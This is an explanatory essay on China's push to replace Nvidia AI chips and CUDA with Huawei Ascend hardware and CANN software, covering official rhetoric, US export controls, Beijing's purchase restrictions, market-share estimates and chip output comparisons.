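# China's case for replacing foreign AI chips and software with domestic ones

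## What is the argument, and where did it come from?

Domestic substitution (国产替代) means replacing foreign products with Chinese ones. In artificial intelligence, these products are AI chips, the processors that carry out an AI model's calculations, and the software that lets programmers use them. The main foreign supplier is the American company Nvidia, and the main Chinese one is Huawei, a telecoms and electronics group whose AI chips are called Ascend. Since October 2022, the United States has limited which AI chips Chinese customers may buy, while the Chinese state has pushed public bodies and companies towards domestic ones.

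AI chips are designed to multiply large tables of numbers quickly by running thousands of small calculations at once. Developers use them for training, which adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit the data, and for inference, which runs the finished model for users. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), first made for video games, already calculated in parallel to draw images, and in 2007 the company released CUDA, software that let programmers use them for other work. When researchers found in the early 2010s that neural networks trained far faster on GPUs, CUDA was already available, so they wrote their code for it. Nvidia supplied libraries tuned to each new chip, and developers built the common AI frameworks on top. A rival therefore has to match Nvidia's chips and also persuade engineers to move years of code to different software. Huawei's counterpart to CUDA is called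 CANN.

Two more Chinese terms come up constantly. "Independent and controllable" (自主可控) is the official phrase for technology that no foreign party can cut off or tamper with. An editor's note in DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments from a Stanford translation project, explains it as freedom from problematic foreign dependencies or interference. Xinchuang (信创) is the state programme that steers public bodies and state firms towards approved domestic information technology. The name is short for "information technology application innovation", and FutureLogic (2021) traces it to a working committee that Chinese companies, universities and research centres founded in Beijing in March 2016. The programme began with ordinary computer processors, the kind Intel makes. World Trade Scanner's *China Localises AI Chips* reports that its assessors now certify AI chips too.

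Senior officials mostly avoid the word "substitution". In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leading body, held a study session on AI under Xi Jinping. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) prints the Chinese account beside a translation. The Chinese text contains "self-reliance" (自立自强) and "independent and controllable", but not "domestic substitution" (国产替代). The Chinese Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *Action Plan for the Stable Growth of the Electronic Information Manufacturing Industry* (2025) couples self-reliance with "opening up" and promises foreign-invested firms equal treatment in government procurement. The phrase "import substitution" comes from a summary added by the plan's American translators. Analysts use the term more freely. The China Project's *Made in China 2025 is back, with a new name* describes Xinchuang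 as requiring domestic substitution of core chips, operating systems, databases and servers. Two official documents are a small sample, but the wording matters somewhat because a country can be capable of supplying itself and still buy abroad, while substitution means buying domestic products instead of foreign ones.

### The premises

No single official text sets out the whole argument. Assembled from several, it runs as follows.

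1. AI is a strategic technology, on which economic and national power will depend.
2. Foreign governments can cut off the supply of foreign chips and software.
3. Foreign chips might let outsiders spy on their users, or disable the machines remotely.
4. Chinese products will improve only if they have buyers.
5. Buyers should therefore switch now, and bear the cost of using products that are not yet as good.

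The threat of a cut-off justifies having a Chinese alternative ready, but it doesn't justify refusing foreign chips that are still on offer, as advocates often want it to. Suppose a Chinese cloud company expects Washington to stop Nvidia's sales next year. It has good reason to want a working Chinese supplier by then, but no reason to turn down Nvidia chips this year. If anything, it should stock up, because chips it has already installed will keep working after an embargo begins.

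The argument justifies refusing foreign chips only if it includes the spying premise or the buyers premise. If someone abroad can switch the chips off, a company's stockpile may fail just when it is needed. And if Huawei's engineers learn mainly from customers' complaints, they miss a chance to learn whenever an order goes to Nvidia. But neither premise clearly justifies refusal by every buyer. Spying is a greater concern for ministries, the armed forces and the power grid than for a company that recommends videos. The buyers premise requires only enough orders to keep Chinese makers improving, and if those makers can already sell every chip they produce, turning Nvidia away brings them no more customers.

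Xi stated the first premise outright at the 2025 study session. According to Xinhua, the state news agency, in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), he described AI as a strategic technology leading a new scientific and industrial revolution. He called for concentrated effort on high-end chips and basic software, and for an "autonomously controllable" system of AI hardware and software. He also listed government procurement among the policies to use, which touches on the premise about buyers without stating it.

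The premise that China could be cut off appears most vividly in Xi's *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* (2016). Xi called other people's control of core technology China's greatest hidden danger, and likened an internet company that depends on foreign components to a house on someone else's foundation. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang made the point about AI in particular in Fuzhou on 29 April 2026, saying that China's AI sector must forge its own path to withstand outside pressure or attempts at suppression (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation*, 2026). Ding also asked for deeper international collaboration on computing power, data and talent, so he was arguing for a domestic alternative rather than for isolation.

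The 2016 speech is again the clearest source for the premise about buyers. "For technology to develop, it must be used," Xi said. He said new Chinese products would naturally have a few problems, which their makers could fix as customers used them. Products that ended as shelved project reports would never develop. This makes the burden on buyers explicit, because the first ones have to work with flawed versions.

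Yet in the speech Xi called two camps "a little too absolute", one wanting to shake off foreign technology altogether and the other wanting to build on it. He proposed importing some technologies if they were secure and controllable, importing and improving others, developing some with partners, and developing the most crucial at home. The leadership's own texts thus leave open which category foreign AI chips belong in.

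### The H20 and the fear of back doors

Chinese regulators took up that question publicly in the summer of 2025. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "back doors" in the H20, a chip the company had designed for China with limited performance to satisfy US rules. A back door is a hidden route by which an outsider could watch or control a device.

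Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for exported chips to carry tracking and location functions, and said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It named no expert, described no test and identified no flaw in the H20 itself.

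The first ground had some basis. Members of Congress had introduced a Chips Security Act that would require location verification on controlled chips, and the White House's AI Action Plan, published the week before the summons, proposed exploring "new and existing" features for that purpose. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security had also warned that some foreign-made chips might contain deliberate back doors, and had suggested using domestic chips and operating systems for key confidential posts. But the American proposals were about verifying a chip's location, not reading its owner's data, and they were not evidence about a chip that Nvidia had already designed.

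Nvidia denied the charge the same day. In a later post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, the company argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 US government scheme for encryption with official access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. The post was aimed at Washington as much as at Beijing, since it opposed Americans who want to make such switches compulsory. Nvidia's denial cannot prove that its chips have no backdoors, but the regulator published no evidence of any. The spying premise is easier to defend as a claim about the future, because Congress could one day order Nvidia to add the features it now says it will never build. That possibility is a stronger reason to be wary of chips designed under such a law than to reject the H20.

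The summons was not a penalty under Chinese law, but Geopolitechs noted that it could lead to a formal security review like the one that the American memory maker Micron failed in 2023. After that review, some operators of critical infrastructure had to remove Micron's products. Within two weeks of the summons, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that authorities had been discouraging a range of firms from using the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. The emphasis on sensitive work fits the spying premise, though the wider discouragement fits the buyers premise better.

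### How the argument hardened

Most of the reasoning predates the American controls on AI chips. According to The China Project, Made in China 2025, the industrial plan Beijing announced in 2015, had the same goal as Xinchuang, which was for China to make and control its own advanced technology. Western sanctions from 2018 onward turned Xinchuang into clear policy, according to the same article. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that Document 79, a confidential directive from September 2022, required state-owned companies to replace foreign software in their IT systems by 2027. If the reported date is right, the directive was issued weeks before the first broad US controls on AI chips.

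The specialists whom DigiChina asked about Xi's 2025 remarks differed over how much they were a reaction to Washington. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute read the passage on chips and software as a direct response to US policy. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was struck by how consistent Xi's account was with earlier party messaging on AI. The 2016 speech supports Toner, at least on the ideas, because Xi was already proposing a "high-end chip alliance" then. A series of US policy actions made it much harder to dismiss the premise that China could be cut off.

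On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released its first broad export controls on advanced computing chips and the equipment for making them. Exporters now needed a licence to sell the best AI chips to China, which officials would refuse by default. Until then, losing their supply of Nvidia chips had been only a possibility for Chinese companies.

The bureau tightened the limits in October 2023 to cover the slower chips that Nvidia had since produced for China. It also put two Chinese designers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in total, on its Entity List of restricted parties. Contract manufacturers would need a US licence before sending finished chips to them, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. A chip that a Chinese firm designed but had made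 abroad could now be cut off just as an American one could, so substitution had to include manufacturing as well as design.

In April 2025 the Trump administration effectively banned the H20 by requiring a licence to sell it, and in July it reversed itself. In return Nvidia would pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales, and China agreed to sell rare-earth minerals and magnets, according to the newsletter article *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*. China's commerce ministry denied having asked for the chip. The reversal restored the supply, but it seems to have strengthened the case for substitution, partly because of how US officials defended it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the H20 as an outdated product whose sale could curb Huawei's growth in China, so anyone in Beijing who held the buyers premise could now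 quote them in support of it. Geopolitechs observed that Chinese scepticism rose sharply after their remarks.

The offer then improved. In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, to approved Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January, replacing presumed refusal with case-by-case review for the H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The conditions deserve attention:

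- Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what the seller ships to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sale will delay no American order.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample of each shipment before it leaves.
- The Chinese recipient must screen who uses the chips remotely.

Even with permission, Chinese buyers are behind American ones in the queue, and officials can withdraw that permission. The testing rule is meant to confirm a chip's performance, but it also sends the chips through an American laboratory, which is unlikely to reassure customers who already fear tampering. Above all, a Chinese AI company gives up a good deal more by refusing the H200 than by refusing a deliberately weakened chip. *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), a Fortune commentary republished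 by ChinaTechNews, says US regulators had approved nearly 900,000 advanced chips for buyers including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu.

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). That changed in November 2026 with a new rule. The bureau said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was meant to prevent firms from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

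The rule took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence if they know that their chips will go into a data centre providing Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulations' measure of computing speed. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a small cluster by current standards. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence, and that exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now generally require a licence.

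This step extends the cut-off premise to machines that Chinese companies neither own nor house, including some they were already using. ChinaTechNews cites an Institute for Progress estimate that remote access supplied a quarter of China's AI computing power, so the exposure is considerable. But a company that has lost its rented chips in Malaysia mainly wants chips in China, and licensed Nvidia H200s would meet that need as well as Huawei's chips would.

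## How does the Chinese state get buyers to switch?

Without state pressure, many Chinese AI companies would buy Nvidia chips whenever Washington allowed it. To get them to switch, Beijing has set rules for purchases made with public money, given technology companies private instructions, held back import approvals and made electricity cheaper for users of domestic chips. It has published very little of this. Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters or the Financial Times. Other outlets repeated those stories, so many articles about a measure may rest on a single original report.

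### Buyers that spend public money

The Xinchuang programme already had a list of approved products, and in late 2025, as Washington was weighing H200 sales, officials began circulating a version for AI chips. It named two Chinese suppliers, Huawei and the chip designer Cambricon, and no foreign ones, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網. The list applies to central ministries, state-owned companies and other public institutions, which together spend tens of billions of yuan a year on such purchases. Officials keep updating it, and it has reportedly grown.

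It is unclear how strictly the list binds these buyers, because the same article describes it in one place as encouraging public bodies to prioritize domestic chips and in another as compulsory. Either way, it doesn't apply to Alibaba or Tencent when they spend their own money.

A second measure is a direct order. *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* cites a November 2025 Reuters report that all new state-funded data centres must use chips from domestic suppliers. Projects at an early stage reportedly also had to remove foreign chips. The government has not published the order, and its reach depends on how much public money makes a data centre "state-funded". If a local subsidy is enough, the order covers many private projects.

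Foreign chips that are already installed would keep working under an embargo, so removing them makes sense only if officials fear tampering or want Chinese makers to get the replacement orders.

### Instructions to technology companies

Private companies are harder to direct because no procurement rule covers them, so regulators have mostly used requests. In August 2025 they discouraged H20 purchases, most strongly for government and security work. Then in September the Cyberspace Administration asked leading technology firms with consumer businesses, including ByteDance and Baidu, to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had launched in July to comply with US limits. Gordon (2025), in *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, attributes this account to a Financial Times story with unnamed sources. The request may have no legal force, but it came from the body that regulates these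 companies' online services.

Days earlier, Chinese officials had announced that Nvidia had broken antitrust law by violating conditions attached to its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox. The finding included no instructions about which chips to buy, but it gave customers another reason to doubt that Nvidia would remain a dependable supplier. Gordon notes that China has used antitrust cases before to show displeasure with US trade policy.

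Pressure also came from Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang, who oversees technology policy. In the summer of 2025 Huawei held a closed-door briefing for him, according to a July 2026 Wall Street Journal account that The Currency republished. Huawei showed him its newest AI chips and its plan for competing with Nvidia. It predicted that within three years China could meet its own needs in "some critical areas" of AI. The Journal also reported that Ding had warned AI companies.

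If the account is right, Ding heard an optimistic forecast from the company with the most to gain if he believed it. Huawei's promise also covered only "some critical areas", which could exclude training the largest models. The account relies on one newspaper's reporting on private meetings, but it fits Ding's public speech in Fuzhou the following April, in which he called for "full-chain breakthroughs in core technologies", as translated in Trivium China's *Beijing to pursue AI self-reliance at all costs* (2026).

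Wendy Chang, an analyst at the German research institute MERICS, sees the campaign as proof of Beijing's "ability to make companies follow its policy" (quoted in MERICS's *Domestic substitution in AI chips*). The H200 is a good test of that ability because this time the foreign chip was strong and Washington was willing to sell it.

### The H200

Nvidia restarted H200 production in March 2026 after Chinese companies placed orders in response to the American offer, and Tencent signalled that it would buy, according to Trivium China. But in late April, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick said Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China.

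Each purchase of Nvidia's chips needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning agency, which decided case by case. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* describes this requirement in its summary of a Financial Times report. There was no public ban for a company to challenge or for Washington to protest against. The approval requirement is a better explanation than the one from the Global Times, a state-run newspaper, which blamed Nvidia for wanting full payment in advance with no refunds. The newspaper called those terms unfair when American policy was so unpredictable. That is a reasonable complaint, but the terms had not stopped companies from placing orders in March.

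By May the United States had licensed about ten companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the retailer JD.com, to buy up to 100,000 chips each. More licences followed, but Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, still described deliveries as negligible in mid-July.

In August Beijing relented a little, and ByteDance and Tencent each received roughly 10,000 H200s on the mainland, about a tenth of the maximum allowance. Regulators wanted most of the rest to stay in Hong Kong, which Tom's Hardware says lacks the electricity to run them. At the end of the month Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026).

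By early November, about 600,000 H200s had piled up in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia still beat its forecast, selling $2.4 billion of licensed products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an assumed $28,000 a chip, that is around 86,000 chips, a small fraction of the stockpile. The estimate is consistent with another Reuters report that several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

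On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China and had none in its forecast. According to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's refusals are an obvious possible cause, but American politics may also have contributed. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) reports that Nvidia's board has set up a committee to oversee national security risks and compliance with export controls. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, left as chief executive that month and returned on 23 November, but there was no sign that shipments would resume.

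The United States may also further limit which chips China can buy. On 29 November, White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said the government would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*).

For most of 2026, Beijing turned away chips that Chinese companies had ordered and Washington had licensed, which goes well beyond having a domestic alternative ready. Letting in 10,000 chips per company looks more like rationing than a complete refusal, since it gives the largest firms some relief and leaves most of their demand to Chinese suppliers. MERICS had written a year earlier that policymakers wanted Chinese companies to fill the demand for chips like the H20.

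### Cheaper electricity and state capital

Other measures make domestic chips cheaper to use or easier to produce. 鉅亨網 reports that large data-centre operators that install them can get up to 50 percent off their electricity bills. MERICS also describes energy subsidies for domestic chips that use more power than foreign ones. Neither source cites a published tariff, and it is unclear how many operators receive the full discount.

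A worked example shows how much such a discount can do. Suppose that:

- an Nvidia data centre draws 10 megawatts all year, and electricity costs 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour;
- a data centre with domestic chips needs 15 megawatts for the same work;
- only the domestic one gets the discount, at the full 50 percent.

The Nvidia operator uses 87.6 million kilowatt-hours and pays 43.8 million yuan. The domestic operator uses 50 percent more electricity, which would cost 65.7 million yuan at the normal price. With a 50 percent discount, it pays 32.9 million, less than the Nvidia operator. If domestic chips need *r* times the electricity, a discount *d* fully offsets the difference as long as *r* × (1 − *d*) is no more than 1. At 50 percent off, the two operators pay the same when the domestic chips need twice the electricity. If they needed two and a half times as much, the domestic operator would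 pay 54.8 million yuan, about 11 million more than the Nvidia operator.

But electricity is a modest part of the cost of buying and running AI chips. If each Nvidia chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.25 kilowatts, the 10-megawatt site holds 8,000 of them. At 200,000 yuan each (roughly the $28,000 assumed above), they cost 1.6 billion yuan, or 320 million a year if they last five years. In the first case, the domestic operator saves 11 million yuan a year on power. It loses that advantage if the chips it needs for the same work cost 3.5 percent more than the Nvidia chips.

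Domestic chips could easily cost more than foreign ones, because a buyer may need many more of them. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system uses about five times as many chips to rival Nvidia's competing systems, according to *China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root*. The electricity discount removes one objection, that domestic chips use too much power to be worth running. But it doesn't help pay for extra buildings, cooling equipment and grid connections, or for the months engineers spend moving code from CUDA to CANN. It also doesn't shorten the wait for a chip that is out of stock.

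State investment funds work on the supply side. The largest is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. The finance ministry, state banks and other state investors set up its third phase in May 2024 with 344 billion yuan of registered capital. The fund is publicly documented, unlike the purchase instructions. It invests in companies that make chips, equipment and materials, which can increase the supply of domestic products but doesn't oblige anyone to buy them.

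### Who supplies the market now

Nvidia has lost a lot of market share in China, but estimates of how much differ. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) cites a chip count by the market researcher IDC, as reported by Reuters. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall, as local chipmakers like Huawei* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites a forecast by the brokerage Bernstein. Deng's *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market* (2026) cites one by the Taipei research firm TrendForce. Huang's own figure, from remarks to investors, is the lowest.

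| Whose figure | What it covers | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, in TechNode | AI chips shipped, first half of 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein, in ABC News | Forecast for 2026 | about 8% | about 50% |
| TrendForce, in Deng | Forecast for AI servers, 2026 | 21% for all foreign suppliers | 56% for all Chinese chip suppliers |
| Jensen Huang, in Tom's Hardware | Remark to investors | zero, down from 95% | no figure |

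IDC's count is the only one of the four figures based on chips already delivered. It found that Nvidia delivered 678,000, down 44 percent in a year, and Huawei 572,000, up from somewhat over 300,000. Those totals are hard to reconcile with Bernstein's forecast. Even if Nvidia shipped nothing after June, Chinese customers would have to take about 8.5 million chips in 2026 for its 678,000 to be 8 percent of the market, and they took about 2 million in the first half. Either Bernstein is measuring something else, such as revenue or a narrower class of chips, or its forecast of Nvidia's share was far too low. Huang's figure of zero can't cover all of Nvidia's sales either. He may have meant only the advanced chips that need a US licence, hardly any of which had arrived when he spoke.

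Estimates for 2025 differ almost as much. Bernstein put Nvidia at about 40 percent, with Huawei roughly level. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm that Kok and colleagues consulted, put Nvidia at 55 percent, while TrendForce put all foreign suppliers combined at only 34 percent of the server market.

Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said in late September 2026 that the company's Ascend chips already outsold Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), which cited The Register. Xu was relying on data Huawei had received, and he conceded that reliable figures on Nvidia's share were hard to gather. By IDC's count, Huawei was still about 100,000 chips behind Nvidia in the first half of the year. It may have passed Nvidia over the summer, since its shipments were rising while Nvidia's were falling. But selling more chips doesn't necessarily mean supplying more computing power,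 because some chips are much weaker than others.

State pressure explains only part of the shift. Reuters attributed Nvidia's decline partly to American restrictions on what it could supply, and the big internet companies have their own commercial reasons to design chips. TrendForce expects those in-house designs to take 23 percent of the server market in 2026, on top of the 56 percent for Chinese chip suppliers. The instructions have not ended Nvidia's sales either. Almost a year after regulators began discouraging purchases of the H20, Nvidia was still the largest supplier in IDC's count, and very few of the chips it had shipped by then can have been H200s.

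## Can Chinese chips and software do the work?

Officials can influence which chips a company orders, but the company still has to get its work done with them. Whether Chinese chips let it do that depends on how fast each chip is, how many Chinese makers can produce, and how easily engineers can run their software on them. The research group Epoch AI has estimated speed and quantity together by comparing what Huawei and Nvidia will produce in 2026.

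The estimate is that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because the chips differ greatly in speed, their output is compared in H100-equivalents. This means dividing each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, which first shipped in 2022, and multiplying by the number of chips. Huawei's output comes to 880,000 H100-equivalents and Nvidia's to 23 million, so the average Huawei chip is worth 0.59 of an H100 and the average Nvidia chip 3.9. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, and they are on average roughly a seventh as fast, so its total is under 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the end of the uncertainty range most favorable to Huawei, the figure is only 6 percent.

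These speeds are theoretical peaks, which a chip reaches only while memory, network and software keep it busy. Epoch AI thinks the real performance of Huawei's chips is probably lower than their specifications suggest, because Huawei's software is less mature.

Comparing Huawei with Nvidia also leaves out both countries' other chipmakers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of China's AI computing production, so adding the other Chinese makers would raise the total to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, just under 5 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei's share were only 50 percent, the Chinese total would still be under 8 percent of Nvidia's. Nvidia's output is a poor measure of American computing power, because other American companies such as Google and AMD make AI chips too, and Nvidia sells to customers all over the world.

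### Why each chip is slower

The Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship chip for 2026, reaches one petaflop (a million billion calculations a second) with 8-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 reaches about two. Nvidia's newer B300 is much further ahead, reaching 13.5 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but faster to process, compared with 2 for the Ascend 950.

A lower price makes up for some of this. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia's B300 costs about $40,000 and Huawei's 950DT, the version of the 950 with faster memory, about $20,000. At those prices, Nvidia's chip does 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar, but the two offer equal memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its memory) per dollar. Huawei has since raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, citing tight component supply, according to *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg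 story in The Straits Times. If the increase started from $20,000, the chip now costs $32,000 and Nvidia's does 5.4 times as many calculations per dollar.

Manufacturing explains much of the gap in speed. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre with its best mass-production process. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, will fit 224 million into the same area for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin. US controls keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China, so SMIC has to make its finest patterns with repeated exposures on older machines, which is slower and costlier. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese replacements for the advanced machines until after 2030.

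Huawei could compensate with larger pieces of silicon, called dies, but a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects fall evenly across a wafer, the share of dies that work is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per unit of area and *A* is the die's area. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of 137-square-millimetre phone chips work. At the same defect rate, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

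The formula helps explain why Huawei went from two dies of about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to two of about 400 in its successor, the 950. At the defect rate in the example, the share of working dies would rise from 18 to 35 percent. Each wafer also holds more of the smaller dies, so SMIC would get over three times as many usable ones. But the smaller dies also make the 950 a weaker chip. Epoch AI's totals imply that it is worth about 0.5 of an H100, against 0.8 for the 910C, which Epoch rates on 16-bit arithmetic because it can't handle 8-bit arithmetic directly. TSMC reportedly made many of the 910C's dies, whereas the 950 depends far more on SMIC, so by this measure Huawei lost some performance by moving production to China.

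Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of transistors. Huawei plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030, two years after Nvidia is due to stack denser layers of its own.

### Why Huawei can't make more

In 2026 memory limits Huawei's output more than anything else. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory dies that sits beside the processor and feeds it data through thousands of fine connections. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has only begun to produce it in quantity. Chinese firms accumulated about 13 million foreign stacks before US controls on HBM took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. It matches Huawei's 1.5 million chips to their likely memory as follows:

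- 750,000 are 950PRs, with slower memory that CXMT could supply.
- 430,000 are 910Cs, with stockpiled foreign HBM.
- 240,000 are 950DTs, with Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 are 950DTs, with smuggled HBM.

The smuggling estimate is highly speculative, as Epoch AI acknowledges. But if the breakdown is roughly right, a third of Huawei's chips this year depend on foreign memory. These chips let buyers do without Nvidia, but because they rely on Korean memory, they are hardly "independent and controllable".

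Huawei works around the shortage by using different chips for the two stages of inference. A model first reads the user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation for each piece of data, so slow memory matters less. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and the chip must read the model's numbers again for each piece. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts and saves its HBM for chips that write answers.

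Epoch AI's projections depend heavily on what memory Huawei can get:

| Year | Huawei's memory | Output in H100-equivalents | Compared with Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | All sources | 880,000 | Under 4% |
| 2028 | Chinese HBM only | About 1 million | About 1% |
| 2028 | The same, plus ten times as much smuggled HBM | About 11 million | About 11% |
| 2030 | Chinese HBM, on optimistic assumptions | 12–18 million | 12–18% of Nvidia's 2028 output |

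If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Nvidia's output of computing power in 2026 would be nearly 200 times Huawei's. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte. By 2028, its advantage in HBM supply should fall to 11 times as the Chinese memory maker CXMT expands, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte should rise to 9 times as its chips improve, leaving a total gap of about 100 times. The 2030 scenario is generous to Huawei because it assumes that China makes 2 million memory wafers a month, well above an outside estimate of 1.4 million, and that Nvidia's output doesn't grow after 2028.

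But the 1 percent figure for 2028 may be too low, because it leaves out chips with slower memory, which make up half of Huawei's units this year. Epoch AI saw no sign on Huawei's roadmap that the company would keep making them. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives newer specifications, including a 960PR for late 2027 with a quarter of the memory bandwidth of its sister chip, which suggests that Huawei may use slower memory again.

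### Joining weaker chips together

Huawei responds that customers need a fast system more than a fast chip. It uses fast links to join hundreds or thousands of Ascend chips into a supernode, which works as one machine. Its CloudMatrix 384 has 384 chips, while Nvidia's comparable rack has 72. Other Chinese companies are also building supernodes. China Daily's *Supernodes emerging as new standard for computing power* (2026) reports that almost every major computing vendor at a Shanghai conference in July showed one.

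Adding chips shortens the time spent on calculation, but not the time chips spend waiting for each other's results. Suppose each step of a job takes a group of Nvidia chips 1 second of calculation and 0.2 seconds of waiting. Seven times as many Chinese chips, each a seventh as fast, would also need 1 second to calculate. If they wait 0.7 seconds, the step takes 1.7 seconds instead of 1.2. Doubling the number of Chinese chips would cut calculation to 0.5 seconds and match Nvidia's 1.2 seconds, provided the waiting didn't increase. If the waiting takes 1.2 seconds or more, adding chips can't match Nvidia's time.

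How long chips wait for data depends on the network. Nvidia's rack lets all 72 chips send data to one another at full speed simultaneously. The CloudMatrix 384 does this too, at less than half the speed per chip. Huawei can't extend such a network to thousands of chips, according to Epoch AI, so its larger design has levels, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a group, and eight groups in a system of 8,192. Neighbouring chips have fast direct links, while data for a distant chip crosses shared connections that can become congested.

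Supernodes therefore suit work that engineers can divide so that most of the heavy traffic stays local. A mixture-of-experts model is one promising case. It contains many sub-networks ("experts") and sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Spreading the experts over many chips gives each chip less to store and calculate, and the messages between chips are small. If the software places experts badly, traffic crosses the whole machine and much of the gain is lost. Huawei hasn't published the speeds between distant chips, which outsiders would need to judge how well its largest systems handle this traffic.

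In September 2026 Huawei announced its next-generation AI chip, the Ascend 960DT. It is due in the first quarter of 2027, nine months early according to *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster* (Cooter, 2026). ServerNews lists it at 2 petaflops with 8-bit numbers, which matches Nvidia's H100 on paper more than four years after the H100 first shipped. Epoch AI had expected Nvidia's lead per chip to reach 17.5 times in 2027, which is Rubin's 35 petaflops with 4-bit numbers divided by the Ascend 950's 2. The earlier release of the 960DT, which reaches 4 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, would cut that lead to about 9 times.

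Huawei's longer-term plans have also become more ambitious, but only for 4-bit performance. It now lists an Ascend 980 for 2029 with 28 petaflops at 4 bits, while Epoch AI had assumed 16 for its 2030 scenario. At 8 bits, the precision used to calculate H100-equivalents, the chip would reach 7.2 petaflops, slightly less than Epoch's assumption implies. The new chip would run models that can use 4-bit numbers faster, but it wouldn't raise the 2030 projection.

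The new supernode, the Atlas 960E, joins up to 4,096 chips. It turns electrical signals into light a few centimetres from each chip, which lets data travel further than over copper and uses less power (Xinhua, *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개*, 2026). Huawei (2026) says this saves more than 550 kilowatts per system and that the whole system reaches 16,000 petaflops with 4-bit numbers. About 1,200 of Nvidia's B300 chips would match that by rated speed.

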